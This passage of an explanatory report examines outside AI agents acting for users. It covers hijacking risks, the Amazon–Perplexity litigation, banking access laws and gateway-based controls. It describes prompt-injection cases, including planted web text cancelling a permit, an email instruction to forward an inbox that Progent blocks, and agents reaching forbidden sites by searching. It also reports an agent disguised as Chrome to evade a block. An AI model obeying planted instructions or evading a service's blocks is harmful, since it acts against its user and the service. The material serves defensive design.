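|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Testing and the extent of the agent's access | Tests of named versions, narrow tokens and confirmation through a channel the agent can't reach |
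| Misunderstanding | Clear rules and validation | Machine-readable descriptions and a preview for the user |
| Stopping, correcting and logging | Control for correction and full logs, and reversibility for repair | Revocable tokens, delays before changes take effect and a partner's agreement to share logs |
| Responsibility | Control, or an enforceable agreement | Contracts and records of what the user authorised |
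| Flooding | Volume | Limits on each person's requests and on their length |

Control matters most for correcting agents, reading their full logs and establishing who is responsible for them. The office can secure some of this from a partner by contract, but not from an unidentified agent. These arguments are therefore good reasons to stop unidentified agents from changing records, but weaker reasons to refuse a tested agent that can cancel one named permit after the resident confirms it. The danger of hijacking is also a reason to restrict the office's own assistant when an operation can't be undone.

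## What is lost when outside agents may not act?

The strict policy keeps out hijacked and careless agents, but it also stops agents that would have done what their users wanted. A user's agent can still look things up and draft a form, but it can't submit the form, cancel a contract or pay a bill. Doing this last step themselves is a small inconvenience for some people, but others may find it hard without help.

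### Whose instructions the agent follows

Suppose the resident has sold her car and wants to cancel a parking app that costs £12 a month. The app company's own assistant can do this, but the company earns money for every month she stays and might instruct the assistant to make several counter-offers first. If 10,000 customers a month ask to cancel and the offers keep a quarter of them for two more months, the company takes an extra £60,000. Her own agent has no such instructions and would cancel without making counter-offers.

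Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that if a person may do something online, she should normally be able to do it through an agent she has authorised. The agent, like a browser, is only her means of using a right she already has. A company might object that it already forbids customers to share their accounts with other people. Pattison and colleagues reply that an AI agent gets nothing for itself, whereas a friend who borrows an account gets something he would otherwise have to pay for.

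That reply addresses lost sales but not hijacking. A hidden line on a web page could lead an agent to cancel a permit, whereas a browser wouldn't act on it. The comparison with a browser therefore works better for an agent that makes a single cancellation its user has confirmed than for one that decides by itself what to cancel.

An agent's loyalty also matters when someone disputes an official decision. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) imagines a single mother whose childcare benefits stop after a government's AI agent flags her bank activity. Her appeal goes from one automated system to another, and she never reaches a person. An agent of her own could collect her bank statements, find the rule the government applied and keep track of the deadline. The government's assistant could do this too, but it would be helping her challenge the organisation that instructs it.

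The organisation can answer that the strict policy leaves most of this help in place. The mother's agent can still gather the evidence and write the appeal, and she only has to send it. The app company could add a one-click cancel button, which would also help customers who have no agent.

A user's agent may also fail to get her a good deal. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a platform controls what shopping agents see and sellers control how their products look. The platform and the sellers can end up jointly exploiting the agents' biases without agreeing to. The simulation gives all shoppers the same agent with fixed biases, so it probably overstates the harm, but it shows that a user's agent still depends on what the platform lets it see.

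### Competition and the security justification

Shops and marketplaces have a commercial reason to block outside agents. If agents ignore adverts, the platform can charge less for advertising. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Walmart's chief technology officer has urged preparation for outside agents that bypass the usual merchandising and advertising.

Agents can also lead shoppers to other sellers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that hosts two products and earns commission on both, while a third is available only from an outside seller. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two hosted products. An agent that searches other sites adds the third, and the platform may lose the sale. A platform that admits only its own assistant can decide whether that assistant searches other sites.

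*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) says that recent reports from the OECD, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission highlight self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products, as a key risk in AI markets. In June 2026 US senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a bill on agents and gatekeepers, which Pattison and colleagues consider close to their own proposals.

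A platform's security concerns may still be genuine. Its customers' agents face the same hijacking attacks as the permit resident's agent, and agents can be expensive to serve. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, although scrapers collecting training data account for most of the automated load. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, has sued Perplexity over access by its agent and could be protecting both its customers and its sales. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) observes that the same restriction can serve safety and exclude rivals.

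Pattison and colleagues propose that such a restriction should address a concrete risk, that no milder measure should work as well, and that the costs should not outweigh the benefits. Evidence of the risk can come from real incidents or security tests. Fraud, server load and other people's privacy are good reasons to restrict agents, but protecting a competitive position is not.

Suppose the app company refuses all cancellations by outside agents because an attacker might hijack one. Tests have shown that this risk is real, but a complete ban is probably not justified, because the company could take the milder step of asking each customer to confirm in the app. A company worried about security should also put its own assistant through the same tests and admit outside agents that pass them. If it refuses to do either, customers have reason to suspect that it is protecting its sales.

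This cost falls mainly on customers of businesses that compete for sales. The permit office has no rival offers to hide.

### People who find forms hardest

Ad Hoc points out that complicated procedures are hardest for people with little time, education or digital skill. In its example, a person applying for disability benefits has to collect documents from several healthcare providers, work out which forms apply and answer follow-up requests in time. Schmitz and colleagues also describe the psychological burden of explaining the same case to one official after another. An agent could take on much of this work.

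There is some evidence that people ask for more when asking is easier. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in which an app for requesting city services in Boston led to a 33% increase in reports. But the people who used the app may not have been those who had struggled most before.

RADAR, the benchmark of 166 countries mentioned earlier, shows how far agents get with public services. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, a preprint by three authors at the World Bank, compared two abilities:

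- **Describing a service.** Four language models answered everyday questions in English about 20 services, such as how to renew an ID card. Two of the models marked the answers out of 10, with up to three points each for official sources, specific detail and depth, and one for openness about uncertainty. Neither marked its own answers.
- **Reaching a service.** Agents looked for a way to get a birth certificate and went as far as the login page. Agents built on all four models read the code of each web page, and three of the models also worked from screenshots. The agents marked each attempt out of 10 on six criteria, and another model checked the marks against the logs.

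Every country scored higher for describing services than for reaching them, by an average of 2.37 points. Saudi Arabia had one of the two widest gaps, with 8.73 for describing and 3.61 for reaching. The United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi's own assistant completes many services, had a gap of about 4.8. Richer countries did not have systematically smaller or larger gaps.

The two scores use different criteria, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. The agents tried just one service, and all of them connected from the central United States. A website that blocks foreign traffic would have scored badly even if a local resident's agent could use it.

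The agents stopped at the login page, so RADAR measures only public reads, which the strict policy already allows. Jordan and colleagues advise removing barriers only for public information, and say that barriers around logins, payments and identity checks often work as intended. The low scores therefore give the permit office a reason to make its rules easier for agents to find, but they don't show what residents lose when an agent can't submit a form.

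Residents may lose more if an office responds to a surge in requests by making it harder for everyone to apply. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done this in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Suppose the permit office accepts parking appeals only at its counter, and an appeal is worth £18 on average, as in the earlier example. A resident with flexible working hours can go at lunchtime. A cleaner who would miss two hours of work at £13 an hour would lose £26, more than the appeal is worth, so she gives it up even though it is just as likely to succeed. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and in-person checks deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Redesigned forms would avoid much of this unfairness, but a large redesign can take years.

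An organisation could instead help these people with its own assistant. *Cutting Through the Noise*, a blog post from the think tank Center for Global Development, describes a pregnant woman who phones a government helpline in her own dialect and is connected to a nutrition coach, without needing the internet. A central service also lets the government set standards for safety and data protection. Such an assistant helps someone who has no agent more than permission to bring one would, but it is less suitable if she wants to dispute a government decision.

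### What people do without an official route

If the permit office offers no official way for agents to act, residents may share their own logins with them. Pattison and colleagues describe people who give an agent control of a browser that is already logged in, or hand over their authentication cookies, the small files that keep them logged in. This can be much riskier than giving the agent an access token. A token might allow one cancellation, but with the resident's login, the agent may be able to do everything she can, including changing her bank account.

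*Agents for the few, queues for the many* says that accountants routinely log in to government tax websites with their clients' credentials. It predicts that only wealthier people will be able to afford AI agents that do the same.

These accounts show that people can get around the missing route, but not how many do, and that number could decide whether a ban makes the office safer. Suppose an agent with a full login causes *k* times as much expected harm as one with a narrow token. Under a ban, a fraction *d* of the people who would have used the official route share their logins instead, and the rest stop using agents for changes. The ban then reduces total harm only if *dk* < 1. If a full login is five times as dangerous, the ban increases harm once more than one in five people switch.

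The office can reply that some people would share their logins even if it offered tokens, because sharing a login is easier. It can also ask for a fingerprint or a one-time code before each consequential action. These checks make a shared login less useful, as long as the agent can't read the code or complete the check itself.

### Certified outside agents

One middle position is to let certified outside agents act for their users. Jordan's essay proposes an "Agent Power of Attorney" that would let a person authorise an agent on an approved list to sign for her in specified services. The government would pay the agent's maker a fixed fee for each application the agent completed successfully, so that people who can't afford an agent could still use one. In many countries, similar rules already let authorised firms manage people's bank accounts with the account holders' permission.

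Zhang and Xu explain the economic case with a model of a user, an agent's maker and a platform. If the platform can ban any agent at will, the maker and the user have less reason to invest in making the agent work well there. If the user can bring any agent she likes, the maker has too little reason to invest in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Under certification, the platform must admit any agent that meets a published standard but may refuse others.

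In Zhang and Xu's simulation of online shopping, the loss of economic value falls from 20.2% under platform control to 9.6% under certification. Certification also does better than both alternatives in 13 of 14 variations of the model. But Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate their argument and did not estimate them from real markets, so the model can explain why certification might help but can't show by how much. Their draft also includes a reminder to check the list of variations against the simulation code before submission.

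A platform that certifies outside agents knows its own systems best, but it may set requirements that rivals can't afford to meet. A government has less reason to favour the platform's assistant, though it may update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu think independent auditors under public oversight are the better choice when the platform competes with the agents.

Slow approval could also make the approved agents less safe. If makers release a new version every two months and approval takes six, the newest agent on the list is three versions behind. Newer models were generally harder to hijack in the security tests described earlier, so residents who use only approved agents could face a greater risk than those who use newer, unapproved ones.

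Established firms may also capture the process and use it to keep competitors out. Jordan's essay cites Direct File, the US tax authority's free tax-filing service, which launched in 2024 after years of resistance from tax-preparation companies. The essay recommends that governments offer a public agent from the start, because capture is difficult to reverse. Jordan and colleagues suggest clear criteria and automated reviews to limit officials' discretion to refuse an agent.

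Certification doesn't replace the user's permission. Zhang and Xu would still have the user confirm high-risk actions, such as irreversible payments, legally binding submissions and changes to security settings.

### The agent prepares and the person submits

The other middle position fits within the strict policy and needs no certifier. The resident's agent finds the form, fills it in and explains it in her own language, and she checks and submits it. One of Ad Hoc's sample screens offers a similar choice. When an agent renewing a business licence finds that the owner's address has changed, the owner can tell it to stop and leave the update to her, to make the update after she confirms it, or to carry on without asking.

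This arrangement keeps most of what a loyal agent offers, including comparing prices and drafting appeals. It is less useful for a task that comes up at night or has to be repeated every week. It also fails if the agent can press the submit button in the resident's browser, so the office should ask for her confirmation somewhere the agent can't reach.

The person also has to be able to complete the last step. A blind resident's agent may fill in the whole form correctly, but she may then get stuck on a confirmation page that her screen reader can't interpret. The office can fix the page, take her confirmation by phone or let a carer act for her. If none of these works, she has a good claim to have a certified agent submit the form, even if the office asks most other residents to submit their own.

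## Can an organisation lawfully keep outside agents out?

In the United States, a company can usually block AI agents from its website or forbid them in its terms of use. It is less clear whether anti-hacking law also applies to the maker of an agent that accesses the site despite a block or ban. Amazon brought a claim under that law against Perplexity, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the claim would probably fail. No other federal appeals court had yet considered how such laws apply to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In some places, banks have less freedom to refuse because the law requires them to deal with licensed outsiders.

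### How the dispute began

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a user tells the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it works like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
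3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others stated in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The appeals court found that this matched how both companies described the system.

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. These terms are stricter than the second rule of the tiered policy, because they bar even an identified agent with the customer's permission from reading her account. The Assistant worked inside logged-in accounts, and Perplexity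 chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it.

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

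Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues (PPC Land, *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, 2026). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. It also told Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney suspended it for a week and the appeals court then extended the suspension until it had ruled.

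### Why the user, and not Perplexity, accessed Amazon

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It is mostly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had;
- obtained information by doing so;
- obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce;
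- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Chesney based her order on authorisation, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a site that gathered people's social networks on one page and, with its users' consent, caused messages to be sent through Facebook. The site carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their logins. On this reasoning, a shopper's permission could not replace Amazon's.

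The appeals court did not reach the question of authorisation, because it thought Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the opinion for a panel of three judges. Its argument runs as follows:

1. To access a computer is to enter it, or a part of it such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court gave this meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
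2. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. The user enters Amazon's computers through her browser, with the Assistant's help.
4. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions. Those activities alone do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

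Therefore, Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers.

Amazon disputed the last step. It argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. It also argued that software that shops by itself differs from a browser that only displays pages. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout. The panel did not fully adopt either comparison. It acknowledged that Power Ventures had lost on facts that looked similar, but pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

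Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, shoppers who asked it to do so might face charges of aiding a crime. The panel doubted that Congress had intended that result.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and covers people who cause access as well as those who carry it out, but the panel still considered the user the person responsible.

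The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. The judges thought Amazon's claim that the Assistant might choose worse prices or delivery options was too abstract. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The security tests described earlier are good evidence that attackers can hijack agents in general, but a company that wants a court to act on that risk should probably also test agents on its own site.

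### What the ruling leaves open

Smith stressed that the panel was not creating a new legal regime for agents. It decided only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. It did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) or in other ways. It also did not decide whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the website.

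The answer may depend on where the agent runs. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that many agents are moving from users' computers to their makers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Suppose two shoppers ask for the same kettle on Amazon, and the same model chooses the same clicks for both, but one shopper's browser runs on her laptop and the other's runs in the maker's data centre. The shoppers would see hardly any difference, but the maker's computer contacts Amazon only in the second case, which gives Amazon a stronger argument that the maker accessed its site.

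The result could also change, according to an article in the National Law Review, if the maker starts tasks by itself, controls the user's login details or helps the agent get around technical barriers.

Wu would replace the architecture test with a purpose test. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's errand has her authorisation, wherever it runs. The agent's maker would lose that protection if it used her session for its own purposes, such as collecting data her task didn't require.

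A website can't see what a user asked her agent to do, so it may struggle to prove that the agent went beyond her instructions. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the maker's records during a lawsuit. Wu's rule also leaves a gap when an attacker hijacks the agent, which then serves neither its user nor its maker. The maker would presumably still be protected from the CFAA. That is reasonable for a law about intentional intrusion, but anyone harmed would have to rely on contract or tort law.

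### The case since August 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The lawsuit continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon alleges that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity had told the judges. If Amazon can prove this, it would undermine the main fact behind the ruling.

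*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Such a claim could avoid the question of whether an agent's actions are its maker's, because an employee is a person who can access a computer.

By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove these claims. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

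### Terms of use and technical blocks

The August ruling does not give agents a right to enter Amazon's store. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 20 September Amazon applied those terms to Muse, a Meta agent that shops and books appointments for people. Muse's users began to see a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

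Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon argues that an agent's maker should respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally do. Constantin reports Amazon's more specific complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because secure storage lets it use them without seeing them.

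eBay's user agreement, in a version that took effect in February 2026, also forbids automated access without the company's permission. It specifically names agents that buy for people, and any process that places orders without human review.

One advantage of terms is that a company can write them to fit its tiers. The terms could allow any agent to read public pages, require agents to identify themselves before logging in for a customer, and forbid agents to place orders. The National Law Review article recommends that terms also cover shared passwords, delegated logins and attempts to get around technical restrictions.

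But terms normally bind only those who accept them. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but the company that makes their agent may not have. Amazon could close a customer's account, but would then lose her future purchases. Wu observes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon had done this to anyone for using the Assistant. To sue the maker for breach of contract, a company would have to show that the maker had agreed to the terms, for example by opening an account to test its agent. Otherwise the company would need another claim, such as that the maker had induced customers to break their contracts.

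A breach of terms doesn't automatically make access illegal under computer-crime law. Wu cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), in which a support firm used automated tools, prohibited by Oracle's terms, to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's own customers. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't violate California's computer-access law, because the customers had a right to the materials and only the method of downloading broke the rules. The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Van Buren*, where a police sergeant searched a number-plate database for money, against his department's policy. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

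The permit office can hardly close a resident's account, because she has no other city to apply to, whereas a shopper turned away by Amazon can buy her kettle elsewhere. If the resident lets an agent use her login, the office could revoke the agent's token or make her change her password, but it would still have to give her some way to renew her permit. A ban on agents may also affect the office's duties towards disabled residents. The office therefore has more reason than a shop to rely on technical controls that block particular requests.

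A service can block an agent by its identity only if it can recognise the agent, and signatures such as Web Bot Auth identify only agents whose operators choose to use them. Perplexity left its agent unlabelled, and Amazon staff spent many hours building tools to detect it. For its riskiest operations, a service can instead ask everyone for a confirmation that an agent can't supply. It then doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form.

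It is also unsettled whether an agent that gets around a block breaks the law. Wu argues that it doesn't if the customer's login is still valid, because the block concerns her choice of software and not her right of access. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a restriction other than a login can make access unauthorised. The National Law Review article lists getting around technical restrictions as one of the facts that might make a maker liable. An agent's maker would be taking a legal risk if it relied on Wu's view, and so would a company that expected a court to treat getting around its block as unauthorised access.

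Amazon is on both sides of this question. Its "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Wu notes that if any website could make an agent's access illegal simply by objecting, those retailers could do the same to Amazon's agent.

### Laws that require access to bank accounts

A bank in the European Union can't ban outside firms from its customers' accounts in its terms of use. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, a customer may ask a licensed firm to do either of two things:

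- **Account information:** the firm reads her balance and transactions, for example to show all her accounts in one app.
- **Payment initiation:** the firm tells her bank to make a payment from her account.

The bank must deal with such a firm even without a contract, and it can't treat the firm's requests worse than the customer's own without an objective reason. It may refuse access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, but must then report the refusal to its regulator.

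The two services correspond roughly to authenticated reads and state-changing operations, and the EU regulates the second more strictly. A firm that only reads accounts needs to register and carry insurance, while one that initiates payments needs insurance, full authorisation and at least €50,000 of capital.

The customer also has to pass strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone she holds and a fingerprint. To let a firm read her account, she usually does this when she first connects the account and then every 180 days. For online payments, she normally does it each time, with exceptions such as small amounts and payees she has marked as trusted. Her approval of a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, so if she approves €60 to the city and a hijacked app then changes the payee, the approval no longer works. This doesn't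 protect her if the app requests the wrong payment from the start and she approves it without reading the screen.

If a payment goes out without the customer's authorisation, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if the bank and the firm that initiated the payment disagree about who was at fault. The bank can then recover the money from that firm if the firm was at fault.

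The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in November 2025 on rules to replace PSD2. The new rules keep the two services separate. They have a transition period of more than a year, so PSD2's requirements still apply in late 2026.

Australia's Consumer Data Right at first covered only reading data. It lets customers tell a company to share their data with an accredited firm, and applied to banks from 2020 and later to energy companies. In 2024 Parliament amended the law so that accredited firms could also initiate actions, such as making a payment, switching provider or updating an address. A company that would ordinarily carry out such a request from the customer would then have to do so when it came through an accredited firm.

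Under the amendment, a minister must declare each type of action before it opens, and by late 2025 no minister had declared any. Australia therefore has a working read tier and a legal design for an action tier. A government that wants to admit outside agents in stages could also start with reads and add actions later, but it should not expect the second stage to follow quickly.

The United States has gone less far. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would require banks to share a customer's data with firms the customer authorises. The data would include the account details needed to set up a payment, but the rule didn't require banks to accept payments initiated by those firms. Banks sued, and in 2025 the Bureau decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished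 reconsidering it.

One disputed point resembles the one in Amazon's case. The statute behind the rule gives rights to consumers, and its definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for that person. (An agent here is a legal representative, not software.) Banks argued that the definition didn't cover commercial firms that collect data for millions of customers. A court that agreed might also doubt that the definition covers the company behind an AI agent.

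| Place | Reading a customer's account | Initiating payments or other actions | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Registered or authorised firms, with her consent | Authorised firms, usually with her approval of each payment | PSD2 applies, with a replacement provisionally agreed in November 2025 |
| Australia | Accredited firms, with her consent | Possible under the 2024 law once a minister declares the type of action | Reading is in use for banking and energy, and no actions had been declared by late 2025 |
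| United States | Firms she authorises, under the 2024 rule | Not required | A court barred enforcement in October 2025 while the Bureau reconsidered the rule |

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The strict version of the third rule would let only the bank's own software make a payment. The EU instead lets outside firms act, subject to a licence, a clear rule on liability and strong customer authentication. This is close to the weaker version of the rule, except that a regulator, rather than the bank, approves the outside firm. It shows that ownership isn't the only workable condition. An AI agent could use this system without a new law by passing a payment to an authorised firm and leaving the customer to approve it.

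But a licence covers a company, and the company's software usually follows fixed steps. A regulator that has approved the company's finances and security knows much less about what its language model will do after reading a malicious web page, and the model may change every few months. To be as useful for AI agents, a licence would have to include tests of particular model versions, and certification would cause delays.

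A payment is also unusually easy to approve, because the amount, the payee and any date fit on a phone screen. "Cancel permit 4417" is almost as simple. But an appeal against a parking fine may run to several pages, and a resident who confirms it with her fingerprint has shown that she wanted to send an appeal, not that she agrees with every statement in it.

The refund rule works because returning €60 fully replaces the €60 that was lost. If an agent wrongly cancels a parking permit in a district with a waiting list, the office can't give the resident her place back without taking one from somebody else. Compensation would help her, but she still couldn't park outside her house, so operations like this need a delay or a confirmation before the change.

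There may also be no company to license. A resident can run an open-source agent on her own laptop, and she is unlikely to have €50,000 of capital or professional insurance. Under the banking model, she would have to use an authorised firm's agent instead. That may be reasonable for payments, but it is a heavy requirement for someone who wants help changing a reminder from post to email.

Finally, when PSD2 began, banks already had regulators who could license the newcomers and settle complaints. Parking apps and city permit offices have no such regulator. Until a legislature creates one or otherwise requires access, these organisations mostly decide for themselves which outside agents to admit.

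## How is a tier boundary enforced, and how does it fail?

The permit office can enforce its tiers by routing every request through a gateway. Suppose the office follows the weaker version of the third rule and has approved the resident's agent for cancellations. When the agent asks to cancel permit 4417, the gateway takes seven steps. The office shouldn't leave any of them to a language model, whether that model runs the resident's agent or the office's own assistant.

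| Step | What the gateway does | What could go wrong if a model did it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate | Verifies the signature and the token | An attacker could simply claim to be the resident's agent |
| Look up the tier | Finds "cancel permit" in the office's own list, marked as consequential | Planted text could describe the cancellation as a routine update |
| Check scope and arguments | Confirms that the token covers cancellations and that permit 4417 belongs to the resident | A hijacked model could put in a neighbour's permit number |
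| Check the mandate | Looks for her approval of this cancellation, and asks her if there is none | A hijacked model could report that she had agreed |
| Execute once | Stores a unique key with the change, so that a repeat has no effect | A model that got no reply could send the request again |
| Log | Records who asked, for whom, and the result of each check | A hijacked model could leave out its own mistake |
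| Allow reversal | Notifies her and waits ten days before the cancellation takes effect | A hijacked model could skip the notice or the wait |

Under the strict version, the request would fail at the scope check.

The table is written as though an attacker already controlled every model. Podala Narasimha recommends designing on that assumption, because careful prompts and input filters make a hijack less likely but can't rule one out. Suppose the office merely told its assistant to ask before each cancellation, and the assistant did so 99.8% of the time. In 5,000 cancellations it would skip the question about ten times, and attackers would look for wording that made it skip more often. A gateway can have bugs too, but its rules are fixed, so the office can test for bugs and correct them.

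The gateway is useless if an agent can go around it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can reach only the gateway and has no network connection to the system it manages. The managed system also enforces some rules itself, such as the ban on deletions by agents, so they still apply if someone bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. The permit database could likewise refuse any cancellation that has no record of the resident's approval.

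Sometimes the gateway won't be able to complete a check. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. If the office's record of approvals is offline, the gateway can't tell whether the resident approved the cancellation, so it should hold the request or pass it to a member of staff. If the waiting-list lookup times out, the office shouldn't tell her that there is no waiting list. (Song proposes a method for designing agents and illustrates it with constructed examples, without a controlled experiment.)

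### Asking the person on a separate channel

Out-of-band confirmation means asking the resident through a channel that the agent cannot read or write to. An emailed code failed this test in one of the Zenity attacks. A text message also fails if her phone copies messages to the laptop where the agent runs. A prompt in the office's phone app that she answers with her fingerprint is safer, unless the agent also operates her phone.

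The office should write the prompt from its own records. If it repeated the agent's description, a hijacked agent could call the cancellation "updating permit details". The prompt should include the permit number, the car, the end date and a warning that the district has a waiting list. Her approval should apply only to that permit, work once and expire within minutes if the agent doesn't use it.

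None of this helps if the resident approves requests without reading them. The office should therefore ask for approval only for consequential operations, so that residents don't get used to tapping "yes".

### Making sure a retry doesn't repeat the action

An idempotency key is a unique value that an agent attaches to one intended operation. The gateway stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the gateway returns the stored result without repeating the operation.

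If the connection drops while the agent is paying a £60 permit renewal fee, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. It can retry safely if the request included an idempotency key. Otherwise, it has to risk either paying twice or letting the permit lapse.

A cancellation can need an idempotency key even though cancelling a permit twice has the same effect as cancelling it once. Suppose the office cancels a permit at 10:00, but its reply to the agent gets lost. The resident then changes her mind, and staff restore the permit at 10:05. When the agent retries at 10:10, it cancels the restored permit. A key would let the gateway recognise the retry as the old request.

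The gateway has to store the key and make the change together, in one database transaction. If it made the change first and crashed before storing the key, a retry would repeat the change. It should also reject a key that is reused with a different permit number. An agent may create a new key for every retry, in which case the gateway won't recognise the retry and could repeat the change. The office can prevent this by letting each approval from the resident authorise only one execution, however many keys the agent sends.

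### Progent and ceLLMate

Researchers have built and tested systems that enforce rules outside the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, and blocks anything not on the list.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. Progent at first lets the agent search only for that email.
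2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. Progent adds permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack.
3. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent limits the posts to that recipient.
4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but the list doesn't include sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

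In Progent, a language model writes the agent's list of permissions and proposes updates to it. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old list with the new one. Progent automatically applies updates that only remove permissions, but any update that adds one needs approval, so a hijacked model can't give the agent new permissions unnoticed. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

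Tool-call checks don't work well for agents that use a browser, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email on one page and delete one on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that an agent forbidden to open a website directly could still reach it by searching for it and clicking the result. Their browser extension therefore checks the HTTP requests that clicks produce. It relies on an "agent sitemap", in which a website's developers list what each request does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. A language model picks, from a ready-made set, the permissions that the user's task needs. The user confirms them, and they stay fixed unless she changes them.

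| | Progent | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool calls and their arguments | HTTP requests from the agent's browser |
| Test set | AgentDojo, with banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and ASB, with ten agent scenarios | 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for software projects |
| Attack success without it | 39.9% on AgentDojo, 70.3% on ASB | No comparable figure, because scripts carried out the attacks directly |
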